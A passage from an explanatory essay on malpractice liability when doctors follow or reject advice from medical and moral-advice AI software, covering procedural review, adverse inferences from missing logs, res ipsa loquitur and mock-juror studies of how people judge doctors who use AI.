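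Berz proposes a similar approach for diagnostic AI. A doctor should have a duty to follow a tool's recommendation only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made that recommendation. If these conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the advice should explain why. If life is at stake and she can't see any reason behind the advice, she may have a duty to investigate further before following it. Doctors already use methods such as peer review and ethics consultation for disputes about a patient's best interests, and Berz would extend these methods to cases where a doctor disagrees with software's advice. Hospitals might eventually need standing panels with members from medicine, data science, law and ethics.

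In the case of the man with pneumonia, a court could ask whether the doctor had talked to the son about his father's values, sought a second opinion and checked that the developer intended the engine for patients with dementia. A judge can answer these questions without deciding whether ventilation was right.

But judging the process has drawbacks. Hospitals may learn to produce a perfect file without giving the decision any more thought. A careful panel can also reach a terrible conclusion, so courts would still need something like the *Bolitho* test for indefensible answers.

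The son must also prove causation. If the doctor skipped the ethics panel, the son must show that the panel would probably have recommended the ventilator, which he can't do if the question divides ethicists evenly. Human rights law helped Pindo Mulla because a seriously flawed process was itself the violation, but in negligence a flawed process usually matters only if it led to harm.

### When the software is opaque and the records are missing

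Opaque software makes it harder to prove what went wrong, but not as hard as people often assume. A patient's expert can test an engine on invented cases of refusal, just as a hospital could. Berz notes that repeated failures of the same kind can show that a harm was a known or knowable risk.

The test works only if the expert has the same version of the software and knows what the doctor entered. A developer may have replaced a chatbot's model several times before the trial. If the hospital kept neither the doctor's question nor the answer, the patient may be unable to show that the software produced any answer about her.

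Berz argues that courts can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have kept it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court drew no inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

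For software, it therefore matters whether someone had a duty to keep the record and whether that duty exists to protect people in the claimant's position. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. But Malette brought her claim almost a year after her transfusion, so a hospital that kept logs for only six months would have deleted hers. Berz doesn't think adverse inferences depend only on such statutes, since doctors have older duties to keep records. Still, a claimant would have a stronger argument for an adverse inference if the law required hospitals to keep logs for as long as patients can sue.

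Judges may also be reluctant to draw the inferences claimants want. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260* (2025) reports an English case about a garage that had not kept proper air monitoring records. The claimant argued that the trial judge should therefore have dismissed one expert's evidence and treated another witness's as proved. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. In Canada, *Manitoba court examines 'adverse inference' in medical malpractice case* (Davidson, 2025) cites a lawyer who said that trial judges decide whether to apply an adverse inference. In that case, a doctor had negligently missed a tumour, but Manitoba's highest court found that his mistake did not cause the patient's death.

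Claimants may also try *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that wouldn't normally happen without it. *Clinical negligence in an age of machine learning* presents this as a possible way round the difficulty of comparing AI errors with human ones, but warns that it leaves much to the judge's discretion. Berz is more doubtful, because even well-tested software makes mistakes and several parties control it. The doctrine might work for an engine that advises treating a competent patient against her will, but not for one that advises against a ventilator, because a careful ethicist might give the same advice.

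Adverse inferences have the same limit. If a hospital has deleted the engine's output, a judge can assume that the score was 0.6 or that nobody read the explanation. But in the ventilator case, the judge could assume every missing fact in the son's favour and still not know whether his father should have been ventilated.

### What mock jurors make of doctors who use AI

Courts have had few opportunities to decide whether a program's moral advice was wrong. *Malette* and *Pindo Mulla* did not involve software. *Rodgers v. Christie*, the case about the pre-trial release tool, depended on whether the tool was a product, and the lawsuit over nH Predict has not reached trial. None of these cases has produced a ruling on the question. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that real negligence cases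 about medical AI of any kind are too rare to show how courts will treat doctors who use it. Researchers have therefore turned to mock jurors.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment that recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed its checks. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

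Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. A higher rating in the table means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, later study | German public | German doctors |
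|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In every group, the doctor who rejected standard advice from the AI got the lowest rating. Rejecting unusual advice did not improve her rating. The American public in 2020 rated her slightly lower for rejecting it than for following it, and the later study found no significant difference in any group. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 in the later study. Perhaps people have become less impressed by AI, but the two samples may also differ in other ways.

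Respecting a competent patient's refusal is standard care, so an engine that recommends a transfusion anyway is giving unusual advice. If jurors treated moral advice like advice about a dose, they would see a doctor who followed the engine as about as reasonable as one who ignored it. That would be bad for the patient, but she has one more reason to bring a battery claim, which doesn't depend on whether the doctor was reasonable.

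Other experiments have tested how people judge doctors who disagree with software that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. In the case where the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

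Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they were told about the software's errors. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's "all clear" was wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. A lawyer could do the same with an engine's advice about refusals by telling the jury how many test cases the engine got wrong. This wouldn't work for advice about futile treatment, because there are no agreed errors to count.

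A later experiment by members of the same research group suggests that the order of work matters too. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when he had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

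This gives doctors a selfish reason to record their own view before they look at the software's advice. But in the refusal case, the record would count against the doctor, since it would show that she had understood the refusal and then overrode it because of a score of 0.6.

Few malpractice claims reach a jury, but Tobia and colleagues point out that a jury's likely decision affects what the two sides settle for.

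These experiments leave out much of a real trial, including competing expert witnesses. They also all concern medical advice, and jurors may react differently to moral advice. People may expect software to be better than a radiologist at finding blood on a scan, but they have less reason to trust it over a patient on whether she should accept a transfusion. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the refusal case and varying what the engine recommends and what the doctor does.
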